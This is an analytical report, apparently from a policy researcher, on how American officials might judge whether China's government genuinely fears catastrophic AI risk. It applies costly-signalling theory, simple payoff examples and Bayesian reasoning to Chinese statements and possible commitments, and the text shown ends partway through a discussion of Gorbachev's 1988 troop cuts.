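# Costly and Cheap Signals of Chinese Concern about Catastrophic AI Risk

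## What is in dispute about China and catastrophic AI risk

The Chinese government has said for years that artificial intelligence (AI) must stay under human control. Outsiders disagree about why. Some think China's leaders fear a catastrophe and would work with other governments to prevent one. Others think the government uses this language to support censorship, bargain over trade or improve China's standing abroad. Nobody outside the leadership can observe its beliefs, so the dispute is about how to interpret its statements and actions.

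For an American official reading the reports of 19 November 2026, this is a practical matter. On that day Xi Jinping, China's president and the head of its Communist Party, met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. According to the Party-run newspaper Global Times, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's "safety risks" and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had said much the same at the White House in September. The official has to decide what the sentence is evidence of, and there are other explanations to hand. Three days before the meeting the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist whom The Straits Times quoted in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thought that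 China needed above all to stop a spiral of export controls, which is reason enough for a friendly tone. Nor was Trump likely to take Xi up on the proposal. Before the September meeting he had said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he had earlier called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax", as DNA India reported in *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*

If the American government believes China is concerned about catastrophic AI risk when it is not, it may give away access to chips in return for promises. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on the National Security Council under President Biden, fears this outcome. He argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Chinese leaders treat safety talks as a chance to obtain the technology they need to catch up. If the government dismisses a real concern, however, it may pass up an arrangement that both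 sides want. Even McGuire grants that a biological weapon built by terrorists with an AI model could be catastrophic for both countries.

### The risks and the models

Here, catastrophic AI risk means the risk that AI causes mass harm, through either loss of control or misuse. Loss of control means that a system pursues ends its operators did not choose and they can no longer stop or correct it. Misuse means that people use a system to cause such harm, for example through a biological attack or a large cyber attack. The term excludes unemployment, biased algorithms and politically unwelcome chatbot answers, although Chinese policy covers each of them extensively. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, used a similar definition for its survey of the field in China. Its programme manager, Kwan Yee Ng, said on a 2024 podcast from the Carnegie Council, an American ethics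 institute, that she and her colleagues had looked for material on cyber attacks, misuse of synthetic biology and systems that escape human control. They also included large-scale disinformation, which is closer to what Chinese censors already police.

These dangers come mainly from frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes over time; Ng's examples in 2024 were GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. China's distance from the frontier may affect how seriously its officials take the danger. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of frontier models as a distant matter while their own models lagged, and that their language has changed as the gap has closed. Her comments appear in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert responses to a speech Xi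 gave in July 2026.

Many of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer who releases one cannot recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a risk framework that China's main AI standards body published in September 2025, whose drafters expected open models to make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Xi nevertheless called for more open source in July 2026. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, explains that the popularity of Chinese open models abroad gives China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Restricting open releases to prevent misuse would weaken that chance.

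### The word *anquan*

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that the word can refer to the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss as AI safety, to protecting a model against hackers, or to suppressing politically sensitive content. Some translators write "safety/security" rather than choose between them, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

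In his July 2026 speech, Xi asked how *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", can be guaranteed once algorithms take part in decisions. The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), uses "security", while the version edited by the newsletter Sinocism, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), uses "safety". English reports of the Shenzhen remark in November differed in the same way. Global Times printed "safety risks", while *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) quoted the state news agency Xinhua as writing "security risks". An American who sees only one of these versions is relying on a translator's guess about Xi's meaning.

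Context sometimes shows what *anquan* means. In July 2024, in the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years, the Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan noted that the clause appears in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while a separate section deals with AI-generated content. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind rather than censorship, though the official commentaries that followed left him unsure which threats. In other documents, the context suggests a concern with censorship. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined a standard on AI *anquan* that the country's internet regulator issued in 2025. Breaches of the Party's "core socialist values" come first in its list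 of 31 main risks.

"Control" is about as hard to interpret. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, also writing for DigiChina, notes that the standard policy term for "controllable" may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Sheehan found that when senior leaders used to ask for "reliable and controllable" AI, the context suggested they meant national control over the technology more than the behaviour of the systems.

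### Three things that "concern" can mean

Even a perfectly translated statement would leave open what kind of concern it expressed. A government may believe the risk is real, put reducing it ahead of its other aims, or be willing to give up money, growth, military advantage or freedom of action to reduce it.

People who believe AI could be catastrophic do not necessarily treat the risk as a priority. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which researchers at a large state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely in the near term. Sheehan often hears Chinese policy advisers express this ranking more bluntly with a Party slogan, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

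The priority a government gives to catastrophic AI risk can also differ from its willingness to make sacrifices to reduce it. A government that puts growth first may still give up a little growth to avoid a disaster, much as a household that cares most about its income still buys insurance. A government that puts preventing catastrophe first might refuse to make sacrifices alone, because a rival's model could cause the disaster anyway. Li Yan, who directs the technology and cybersecurity institute of a Chinese state think tank, describes the position of China and the United States as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither side will press the pause button by itself, in *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, an essay on the September summit in Washington. On that account, how much a government is willing to sacrifice may depend on what the other government does.

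From here on, this report calls a government concerned if it would give up something of value to reduce catastrophic AI risk, and unconcerned if it would not, whatever it believes. The American official needs this sense most, since an agreement that limits AI requires each party to give something up. It is also the sense of concern that actions can reveal, because an outsider can often estimate what a government gives up by acting.

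### Who can act for China

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It quotes Xi, his premier, a vice premier, an ambassador, a standards body, a safety association and several scientists. One of the scientists, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction and signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. His signature does not mean that China is offering to pause, and the other quotations call for similar care, in varying degrees, as evidence of China's position.

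The Party leadership comes closest to speaking for the state. It sets the direction that ministries follow, and Xi's words carry the most weight. But the leaders do not carry out policy themselves. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, on the talks that the two presidents agreed to in May 2026, warns that endorsement from the top yields "a channel rather than a process" if no agency can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step.

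Ministries and regulators can bind firms, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has done so repeatedly. But several of them compete to lead on AI, and one ministry's text does not necessarily express the leadership's view. In 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published a set of ethical norms, including that AI should always be under human control. Sheehan treats the norms as soft law from a single ministry. Two years later Xi put almost the same phrase into his Global AI Governance Initiative, and Sheehan argues that it became a principle of the top leadership only then.

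Below the regulators, it is harder to separate the state from society. TC260, the standards body that published the 2025 risk framework, sits under the Cyberspace Administration, but researchers from universities and from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped to write the framework. It is not binding, but it could become so. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, observes that regulators often cite voluntary standards in their rules, which eventually requires firms to follow them. State think tanks are just as mixed. The report that ChinAI translated had four authors, who came from a state research academy, an industry alliance and two ministries, one of them the Ministry of Public Security.

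Firms have customers and reputations to look after, and they need the regulator's approval before they launch a model to the Chinese public, so a company's precaution may be its own choice or a response to official pressure. Academics fill the government's advisory bodies and, in Sheehan's account, have more influence on policy than their American peers, while business leaders have less. But Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* includes a caution that China's political realities make publicly stated views hard to take at face value. A scientist may be voicing a private conviction, staying within what the authorities permit, or both.

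An act therefore counts as the state's own when the leadership takes or orders it, when a regulator requires it, or when the state knowingly gives something up for it. A company's pledge or a professor's warning shows at most that the authorities tolerate it. That tolerance means something, because the authorities could stop either, but it is much weaker than a commitment.

### How outsiders read the record

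Foreign and Chinese observers who write for a Western audience read the evidence in roughly three ways. Concordia AI and MIRI are hopeful. Concordia's Ng said in 2024 that China was "more invested in AI safety and risk mitigation than many may realize", and MIRI's memo describes a consistent Chinese willingness since 2017 to engage on global AI governance. Colville is sceptical of the same language and holds that "China's first priority is control for political ends". McGuire is also sceptical, but because he thinks fear of falling further behind the United States drives Chinese policy. Several researchers connected with the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, take a middle position and call the evidence early or mixed. In 2024 Sheehan saw mounting signs that Chinese scientists and officials shared the worry about extreme risks, but a "mixed picture" of what the Party meant to do.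 Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest studied China's new AI safety association for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) and judged that the government backed it mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. A related commentary, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, calls frontier safety "a secondary priority" for China, behind AI development and economic growth.

These readings contradict one another less than they seem to, because they often address different kinds of concern. Ng relies largely on what Chinese experts and leaders recognise as dangerous and how much work they have begun. Colville focuses on what regulators prioritise. McGuire most directly addresses what China would give up, and he expects it to refuse any measure that would seriously hinder its attempt to catch up.

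## When an action reveals what a government believes

American officials cannot see what China's leaders would give up to avoid an AI catastrophe, but much of what those leaders do is public. Leaders who did not fear a catastrophe and only wanted to look responsible would take some, but not all, of the actions that worried leaders would take. In the 1970s, economists worked out how employers could use this kind of difference when hiring, and political scientists have since adapted their answer to rival states.

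### Spence's job applicants

An employer cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant claims to be good. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed how education can help the employer choose even if it teaches nothing useful. In his example, some applicants will produce 1 unit of value for the firm and the others 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level and 1 to everyone else.

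If the required level of education is 1.5, a less productive applicant who studied would earn 2, pay 1.5 and keep 0.5, which is less than the 1 he gets without studying. A more productive applicant pays only 0.75 and keeps 1.25, so she studies. The employer finds that the educated recruits are worth 2 and the others 1, as he expected, and keeps hiring the same way. Any required level between 1 and 2 has this effect.

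Economists call the hidden characteristic, here productivity, the applicant's type. An action separates the types if only one type would take it. If both would, the types pool, and the employer learns nothing about the applicant's type from seeing the action.

Education sorts applicants only if it costs the productive ones less. If it cost everyone the same, any reward large enough to get productive applicants to study would get the others to study too. Spence shows that all applicants may then study simply because the employer would assume that anyone without the qualification was a poor worker. They all bear the cost of studying, but the employer learns nothing about which of them are productive.

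Even a difference in cost does not guarantee a useful signal. Spence imagines that education comes only in amounts of one or three units. Less productive applicants would also get one unit, and three units would cost productive applicants more than the higher wage is worth. A government could face the same problem if its only options were gestures that any government would make and sacrifices that even a worried leadership would refuse. Spence adds that education may stop working as a signal if it raises productivity a great deal, because everyone then has a good reason to get it.

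The employer hires many people, sees how they perform and corrects his mistakes, but the American official is dealing with one Chinese government and may never learn whether she judged it correctly.

### Signals and indices

Spence borrowed the word "signals" from *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), a book on diplomacy by the political scientist Robert Jervis. A profile of Jervis, *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, summarises the book's main distinction, which is between signals and indices. An actor can send signals of its intentions "on the cheap", whether or not they are true. Indices are evidence of how the actor will behave that is too costly to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is. For example, a general's announcement that he will not advance is a signal, while his army's lack of fuel is an index.

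Spence used the words a little differently, keeping "index" for traits that a person cannot change, such as age. Later writers on international relations mostly call both kinds of evidence "signals" and contrast costly signals with cheap talk, statements that a speaker can make or go back on without losing anything.

Jervis's distinction is still useful because it draws attention to faking. Once a government knows which evidence foreigners look for, it has a reason to produce that evidence. If American officials reveal that they judge Chinese concern by the number of AI safety institutes, Beijing can open more institutes. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock 2023) raises the same problem for AI companies that want to appear responsible. A signal can stop being evidence of good conduct when the companies sending it know what reward it earns. Evidence that a government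 never meant foreigners to see, such as an internal budget or an order to its own officials, is less likely to be faked, though outsiders seldom obtain it.

### Reassuring a rival

An applicant who studies and is not hired has wasted some money. A government that makes a concession to a rival runs a worse risk, because the rival may exploit the concession. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, trustworthy states prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting each other, untrustworthy states prefer to exploit, and neither side knows which kind it faces. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

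A simplified example with invented numbers shows how willingness to run risks can separate trustworthy states from untrustworthy ones. A state that makes a concession loses 4 if its rival exploits it. If the rival reciprocates, a trustworthy state gains 6 from the resulting cooperation, but an untrustworthy one gains only 2. A state that makes no concession gains and loses nothing. If both types see a 50% chance that the rival will reciprocate, the trustworthy state expects to gain 1 and makes the concession, while the untrustworthy state expects to lose 1 and does not. At 80% both would make it, and at 30% neither would. How much an observer can learn from a concession therefore depends on how much the state making it trusts its rival.

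Kydd applied his theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Arms cuts, for example, can reassure other states because a state that wants to expand gives up its means of doing so, while a state that wants only security loses less. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model on laboratory subjects and reported strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. The result is encouraging for the theory, although laboratory subjects face much lower stakes than governments do.

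Domestic measures usually carry less of this risk. Most of the benefits and drawbacks to China of a safety rule for Chinese firms do not depend on how the United States responds. A government that distrusts the United States can adopt such a rule without first judging whether the Americans will do the same.

In all these cases, the action is informative because it would be costly to a government that was only feigning concern. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) argues that a credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender but need not be costly to an honest one. Yoder doubts that well-meaning states can often find signals that cost them nothing. Most of the ways scholars have proposed to reassure a rival, such as reducing armaments, also expose a peaceful state to danger from third parties.

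### The separating condition

The same reasoning gives a test for acts that bear on AI. It uses four quantities, measured in any common unit:

- *b* is the gain from being believed, such as looser American export controls or a better reputation abroad.
- *v* is the value that a concerned government puts on the reduction in catastrophic risk itself. For an unconcerned government it is zero.
- *p* is the side benefit, a gain from the act that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, such as easier censorship, protection of know-how or bargaining power.
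- *c* is the cost of the act.

An unconcerned government acts if b + p ≥ c. A concerned government acts if b + p + v ≥ c. The act therefore separates them only when

b + p < c ≤ b + p + v.

Both types of government act if the cost is at or below the lower limit, and neither acts if it is above the upper limit. In Spence's model, the cost of education differs between types, while here both types face the same cost but benefit differently from acting. The two versions are equivalent because a concerned government recovers v, so its net cost is only c − v.

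The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for China. Let b = 4, v = 5 and p = 0. An act then separates the two types if it costs more than 4 and no more than 9. If an act costs 8, an unconcerned government declines because it would gain only 4, while a concerned government goes ahead because it would gain 9.

Now suppose the act also brings a side benefit of 6. For example, the act might be a compulsory test for new chatbots that helps the regulator catch political content as well as dangerous capabilities. The unconcerned government would now gain 10 at a cost of 8, so it acts too, and the act no longer separates the two types even though its cost is the same. With this side benefit, only acts that cost more than 10 and no more than 15 would separate them.

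In this example the side benefit moves the informative range upwards without changing its width, which always equals v. A government with strong concern has many ways to show it, while one with v = 1 could prove its concern only by an act whose cost fell between 4 and 5.

The range also shifts with the reward for being believed, b. If b rises from 4 to 9 and there is no side benefit, an unconcerned government will accept a cost of 8. An American offer of advanced chips in return for signs of concern would have this effect, which gives more reason for McGuire's worry about trading chips for promises. A Chinese government that accepted the offer might well be concerned, but the size of the reward would make it hard to tell.

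Yoder argues that this reward is large for a rising power even when nobody makes an explicit offer. A rising state with hostile aims gains by cooperating while it is weak, because early hostility would provoke stronger states to hold it back. His example is China in the early 2000s, whose cooperation with American-led institutions helped it avoid containment and keep growing. American observers therefore could not infer much about China's long-term aims from that cooperation.

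Advanced AI could make the problem worse. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If an aggressive government expected such systems to give it an overwhelming advantage, it would make large sacrifices to appear harmless until it had them. The argument applies equally to China if it expected to catch up.

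The side benefit is perhaps the hardest of the four quantities for an outsider to estimate, because governments do not disclose how much each motive contributed to a decision. Yoder observes that a state with hostile aims has reason to present its cooperative acts as motivated by whatever the other side cares about most. A ministry that tightened model testing to police speech would naturally describe the measure to foreigners as AI safety.

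A government may also support a joint agreement for benefits unrelated to the risk it addresses. Yoder holds that signing an arms control treaty is credible evidence of good intentions only if the treaty favours the other party, because a hostile state would also sign one that improved its relative position. By the same logic, if China is behind in AI, its support for a pause that binds both China and the leader would reveal little about whether it fears a catastrophe. China would welcome the pause either way, because it would stop the leader from pulling further ahead.

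### From an act to a probability

The official cannot measure these quantities precisely enough to be certain that only a concerned government would take a given act. She can still estimate how much more likely the act is from one type than from the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a concerned government would act divided by the probability that an unconcerned one would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines this ratio with the prior, which is the probability she gave to concern beforehand:

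odds of concern after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio.

Suppose her prior is 30%. Then out of 1,000 governments that all look like China's from outside, she would expect 300 to be concerned and 700 not to be. Consider first an act that 90% of the concerned governments and 80% of the unconcerned ones would take, such as a general statement that AI should be safe. In that case, 270 concerned governments and 560 unconcerned ones would act. About 33% of those 830 are concerned, so seeing the act should raise her estimate only slightly.

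If 40% of the concerned governments and 5% of the unconcerned ones would take a different act, then 120 concerned governments and 35 unconcerned ones take it, and about 77% of those that do are concerned. If the official does not see this act, she should lower her estimate only to about 21%, because most concerned governments would not have taken it either.

| Illustrative act | Probability if concerned | Probability if unconcerned | Likelihood ratio | Belief after seeing it | Belief after not seeing it |
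|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 1.1 | about 33% | about 18% |
| Rare | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | about 77% | about 21% |

In the last column, the absence of the common act lowers the estimate slightly more than the absence of the rare one. If Chinese leaders suddenly stopped saying that AI must remain under human control, their silence would deserve more attention than any one of those statements.

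These estimates depend mostly on how likely an unconcerned government is to take the act. If 20% of unconcerned governments would take the rare act, rather than 5%, seeing it would raise the estimate only to about 46%, instead of 77%. Changing the figure for concerned governments from 40% to 50% would move the estimate only from 77% to 81%. An observer judging whether an act is good evidence should therefore focus mostly on why an unconcerned government might take it.

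People who agree on a likelihood ratio can also still disagree about whether China is concerned, even after a single strong piece of evidence, because they start from different estimates. After seeing the rare act, a sceptic who began at 10% would reach about 47%, and an optimist who began at 60% would reach about 92%.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up if they are independent. Ten independent statements, each as weak as the common act, would together raise the official's estimate from 30% to about 58%. But when ten officials repeat one approved phrase, the evidence is much closer to that of a single statement. This problem affects any long list of Chinese quotations about AI risk, including MIRI's, because many of the speakers follow the same leadership.

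Real observers react partly as the theory predicts, though they do not calculate in this way. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) ran experiments on four kinds of cost. For three of them, people found a low-cost signal no more credible than a free one, but found a high-cost signal more credible. They would respond this way if they assumed that anyone would accept a small cost. But people who were simply impressed by large costs would respond in the same way, and would be fooled by a costly act with an even larger side benefit. In *Political Signaling in an Uncertain World*, a profile published by Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), Yoder himself says that people's beliefs are not fully rational and that signalling in practice departs systematically from the models.

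### Degrees of concern and uncertain senders

A government can be concerned to any degree, so its v could be anything from zero upwards. Spence notes that his model can accommodate many groups or a continuous range. A government that carries out an act must then have a v of at least c − b − p. If b = 4 and p = 0, carrying out an act with c = 7 shows that v is at least 3. If the same government then refuses a comparable act with c = 9, its v is below 5. An observer could in principle narrow the range act by act, if her estimates of c, b and p were right.

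Concern can also differ in kind. Spence points out that a qualification may be a signal for some jobs but not others, because its cost may be related to one ability but not another. A government that accepted real losses to keep biological design tools away from terrorists would show concern about misuse, but not a willingness to slow the development of systems that might escape control.

The sender also has to guess how the observer will respond. Suppose that being believed is worth 4 to China, but its leaders see only a one-in-four chance that Washington will believe them, so the expected gain is 1. With v = 5 and no side benefit, the acts that separate a concerned government from an unconcerned one now cost more than 1 and no more than 6. A concerned government would have taken an act that costs 8 if it had expected to be believed, but now it will not. An act that costs 3 has become good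 evidence, because an unconcerned government would not take it for an expected gain of 1. An official who overestimates how much trust the Chinese expect will dismiss the cheaper act too quickly.

An observer's scepticism can change how much an act reveals. If Washington treated the earlier example, an act that costs 8 and has a side benefit of 6, as proof of concern, both concerned and unconcerned governments would take it, and it would prove nothing. If Washington ignored the act, only a concerned government would still find it worthwhile. Neither response is stable, because each leads to behaviour that shows it to be mistaken. If the reward instead rises in proportion to Washington's confidence, and the prior is 30%, the stable outcome is that unconcerned governments take the act about 43% of the time. Seeing the act then raises Washington's estimate of concern to 50%, which makes it moderate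 evidence, between the separating and pooling cases.

Governments also address several audiences at once through what they say and do, and Rosenstock notes that a public signal can mean different things to different observers. Chinese citizens may read a new safety rule as protection against fraud, developing countries may read it as leadership, and Washington may read it as a hint about negotiations. Part of the government's gain from being believed then comes from other audiences believing it about something other than catastrophic risk, and for the official's purposes that part is a side benefit.

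The standard models also assume that a government's type stays fixed. Patell and Guest object that officials are replaced or change their minds, so a signal that was credible when a government sent it may not predict its later behaviour. China's type could change in either direction. Xiaomeng Lu observed that Chinese officials took frontier risks more seriously as their own AI models improved, which suggests growing concern, but the prospect of overtaking the United States could make them less willing to make sacrifices. Beijing's actions when its models lagged far behind are therefore weak evidence of what it would give up once they had caught up.

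## Four kinds of cost and five questions for scoring an act

In the separating condition, the cost of an act is a single number. The American official also cares when China would bear the cost and whether it could avoid it. A laboratory for testing AI models costs money this year, whatever happens next. A promise to limit training may cost nothing for a decade, and after that it may cost something only if China breaks it.

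### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands by making a threat or promise that they would suffer for abandoning. Fearon had in mind audience costs, the punishment that people at home impose on a leader who goes back on his word. Or leaders can sink costs by taking on an immediate cost that they cannot recover whatever they do later, as in Fearon's example of mobilising troops.

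A sunk cost shows how much a government cares, but it doesn't change the government's later choices, because the money is gone either way. Tied hands do change those choices, because the government faces a penalty if it breaks its commitment. An honest government never incurs that penalty, so tied hands can cost it little.

Suppose a government can promise not to train AI models above a certain size. As in the earlier examples, being believed is worth 4, and a concerned government values the reduction in risk at 5. The freedom to train larger models is worth 7. If the penalty for breaking the promise is 3, an unconcerned government promises and then breaks its word. It gains 4 and 7 and loses 3, which leaves it with 8, compared with 7 for refusing. If the penalty is 8, it refuses, because breaking the promise would leave it with 3 and keeping it would leave it with 4. A concerned government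 promises in both cases and keeps its word, because that is worth 9. Both governments promise when the penalty is 3, so the promise is then no evidence of concern, but it is good evidence when the penalty is 8.

### Quek's four mechanisms

Quek points out that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ both in when the signaller incurs them and in whether they depend on its later conduct. Combining these two differences gives four mechanisms. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The examples in this table adapt theirs.

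| Mechanism | When the government pays | Does the price depend on later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models before release |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Building a national facility for testing models |
| Installment costs | Later, once or in a series | No | Years of accounting for the AI chips in data centres |
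| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it recovers some of the price by keeping its word | Research on models whose workings people can inspect |

Quek illustrates installment costs with a nuclear base in an allied country. The construction cost is sunk, while the upkeep, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year for a NATO base, is paid in installments. A government can usually stop paying installments, so Quek thinks such a signal may need a tied-hands promise to support it. For example, China could promise ten years of chip inspections and end them in the third year.

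Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. The evacuation made his threat to fight more believable because it would have made a war less costly, though no easier to win. In the AI example, a government that pays for research on inspectable models will later find it cheaper to require developers to explain how their models work. Such a return makes a promise more believable only if it depends on keeping the promise. If inspectable models also sell better abroad, that gain is a side benefit, because the government collects it whatever it does about safety.

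Reducible costs were also the exception in Quek's experiments, because they made a threat more believable even when the cost was only 2 on a ten-point scale. However, the test was favourable, since the 1,707 American adults who took part read about a country that threatened war over territory and would recover the full cost by carrying out the threat. People may also judge threats of war differently from promises of caution.

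Most acts combine several mechanisms. If China announced a licensing system for frontier models at a summit, the announcement would tie its hands a little, setting up the licensing office would sink some money, and the yearly tests would be installment costs. CSET lists licensing requirements under sunk costs, but that would overstate how much is sunk in this case, because a ministry can repeal a licensing rule, most of the expense recurs, and companies bear much of it.

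### Noisy and multiple signals

*Decoding Intentions* examined three cases: military AI and autonomous weapons, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI" that respects rights and privacy, and companies' releases of large language models. CSET concluded that more actors now send signals than during the Cold War, and that there are many opportunities to misread them. Some signals are unintentional, and others are costlier than the sender meant them to be. Promoting democratic AI, for example, could alienate US partners who do not share those values and expose the US to charges of hypocrisy.

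A government and its companies may also send several signals at once, which can support or contradict one another. According to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, combined words and actions from the public and private sectors "can be a powerful source of costly signaling". But if Beijing warns about misuse and a Chinese company then releases an open-weight model with few safeguards, the official must work out which reflects policy. The company may have acted before any regulator considered the matter. CSET recommends that governments discuss such cases with competitors in advance, so that each side knows how the other will interpret them.

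### Promises about powerful AI

Patell and Guest tested the four mechanisms on American promises not to use powerful AI against rivals. They identified two obstacles, which they call power shift and type shift.

With power shift, the gains from breaking a promise may outgrow a penalty that looked sufficient when the promise was made. In the example above, suppose the value of training larger models rises from 7 to 20 after a concerned government has promised not to train them. Even with the penalty of 8, the government now gets 16 if it breaks the promise and 9 if it keeps it. Patell and Guest add that penalties may shrink. A state that dominated all others would have less reason to care about its reputation, and a sum of money that seems large today might be trivial after an AI-driven boom.

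They doubt that sunk or installment costs can solve this, because an aggressive state would accept any such cost that a restrained one would. They find reducible costs more promising, such as an escrow in which a government hands over assets and gets them back only if it keeps its word. The assets would have to be very valuable, though, and governments have little experience with such arrangements.

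Patell and Guest use "type shift" to mean a change in a government's aims after it has sent a signal. They think adversaries will especially fear such a change when the government is close to gaining great power, because no official has ever been in that position. They suggest regular diplomacy can help by renewing the reassurance.

Both problems apply to China, although Patell and Guest wrote about American restraint. Power shift matters most for promises about models that China cannot yet build. If Chinese companies lack the chips to train beyond some limit, a pledge to stay below that limit costs nothing now, and the official learns little about what China would do once it had the chips.

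Their argument against sunk costs applies less well to precautions against loss of control. A state that breaks a promise of restraint gains while its rivals suffer, but a state that abandons these precautions also endangers itself. As AI becomes more powerful, a concerned government may therefore value them more. If the reduction in risk rose in value from 5 to 13, the government in the example would keep its promise even when larger models were worth 20, because keeping it would be worth 17 and breaking it 16.

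### Whether a one-party state can tie its hands

Audience costs require an audience that can punish the leader. China's leaders face no competitive elections and control the press, so they may face little punishment at home for breaking a promise about AI. If so, a public pledge from Beijing is close to cheap talk, and only acts that are costly in themselves are worth much as signals.

Quek, however, cites research suggesting that audience costs exist in authoritarian states too. Leaders who don't answer to voters still depend on other members of the elite, who can remove them if they can organise without being caught. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues did this in the Soviet Union in 1964, after securing the secret police's support. Elites are much less likely to remove a ruler who personally controls the security services and decides who holds office. Military disputes between 1946 and 1999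 fit this account. The estimated chance that the other side would respond with force or threats of its own was about 27% when the challenger was a single-party state or a democracy, and about 48% when it was a personal dictatorship.

China has features of both. It has a long-established ruling party with collective bodies at the top, but Xi leads the Party and commands the armed forces, and in 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential term limit. Foreigners also see little of what happens among the leaders, and a threat of punishment they cannot see does not make a promise more credible to them.

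The evidence from military disputes is also about threats rather than promises. Colleagues who would blame a leader for an empty threat might not blame him for breaking a promise to Washington, particularly if China gained by it. Patell and Guest have the same doubt about American voters, though they also cite a survey experiment in which audience costs helped make assurances credible. An AI pledge would probably tie Xi's hands only if powerful people in the Party had their own reasons to want it kept, as security officials might if they feared AI-assisted biological attacks.

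Weiss (2013) considers a different audience, the nationalist public, in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*. Protests are dangerous for an authoritarian government to allow and costly to suppress, so foreigners can learn something from either decision. Chinese authorities permitted anti-American demonstrations in 1999, after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. They stopped such demonstrations in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Weiss argues that these choices affected what American officials believed about China's resolve. Letting crowds gather makes it harder for a government to compromise. Suppressing a protest can be a credible signal of reassurance, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' (2014) summary of her later book.

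No comparable crowd has demanded protection from an AI catastrophe. Nationalists would be more likely to object if China accepted limits that the United States wanted than if it later broke them. Public opinion would therefore do little to enforce an AI pledge, but it could make the pledge politically harder to make. If Beijing accepted a limit on its frontier models and then had to silence nationalist complaints about it, the official could count that domestic opposition as part of the evidence.

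### Gorbachev's troop cuts

The standard example of successful reassurance is Mikhail Gorbachev's speech at the United Nations on 7 December 1988. He announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth, within two years. According to the official English text excerpted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988), the cuts would be unilateral and would not wait for arms talks. The Soviet Union would also withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe by 1991.

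Other parts of the announcement were more informative than the figure of 500,000. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, Gorbachev wanted to reform the Soviet economy and believed that this required lower military spending. Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, a sceptical assessment from the time, noted that the Soviet Union was running short of recruits for a force of about 5.1 million and questioned whether the cuts would fall on combat troops or construction brigades. A Soviet leader who still hoped to intimidate Western Europe could have sent half a million construction workers home to save money.

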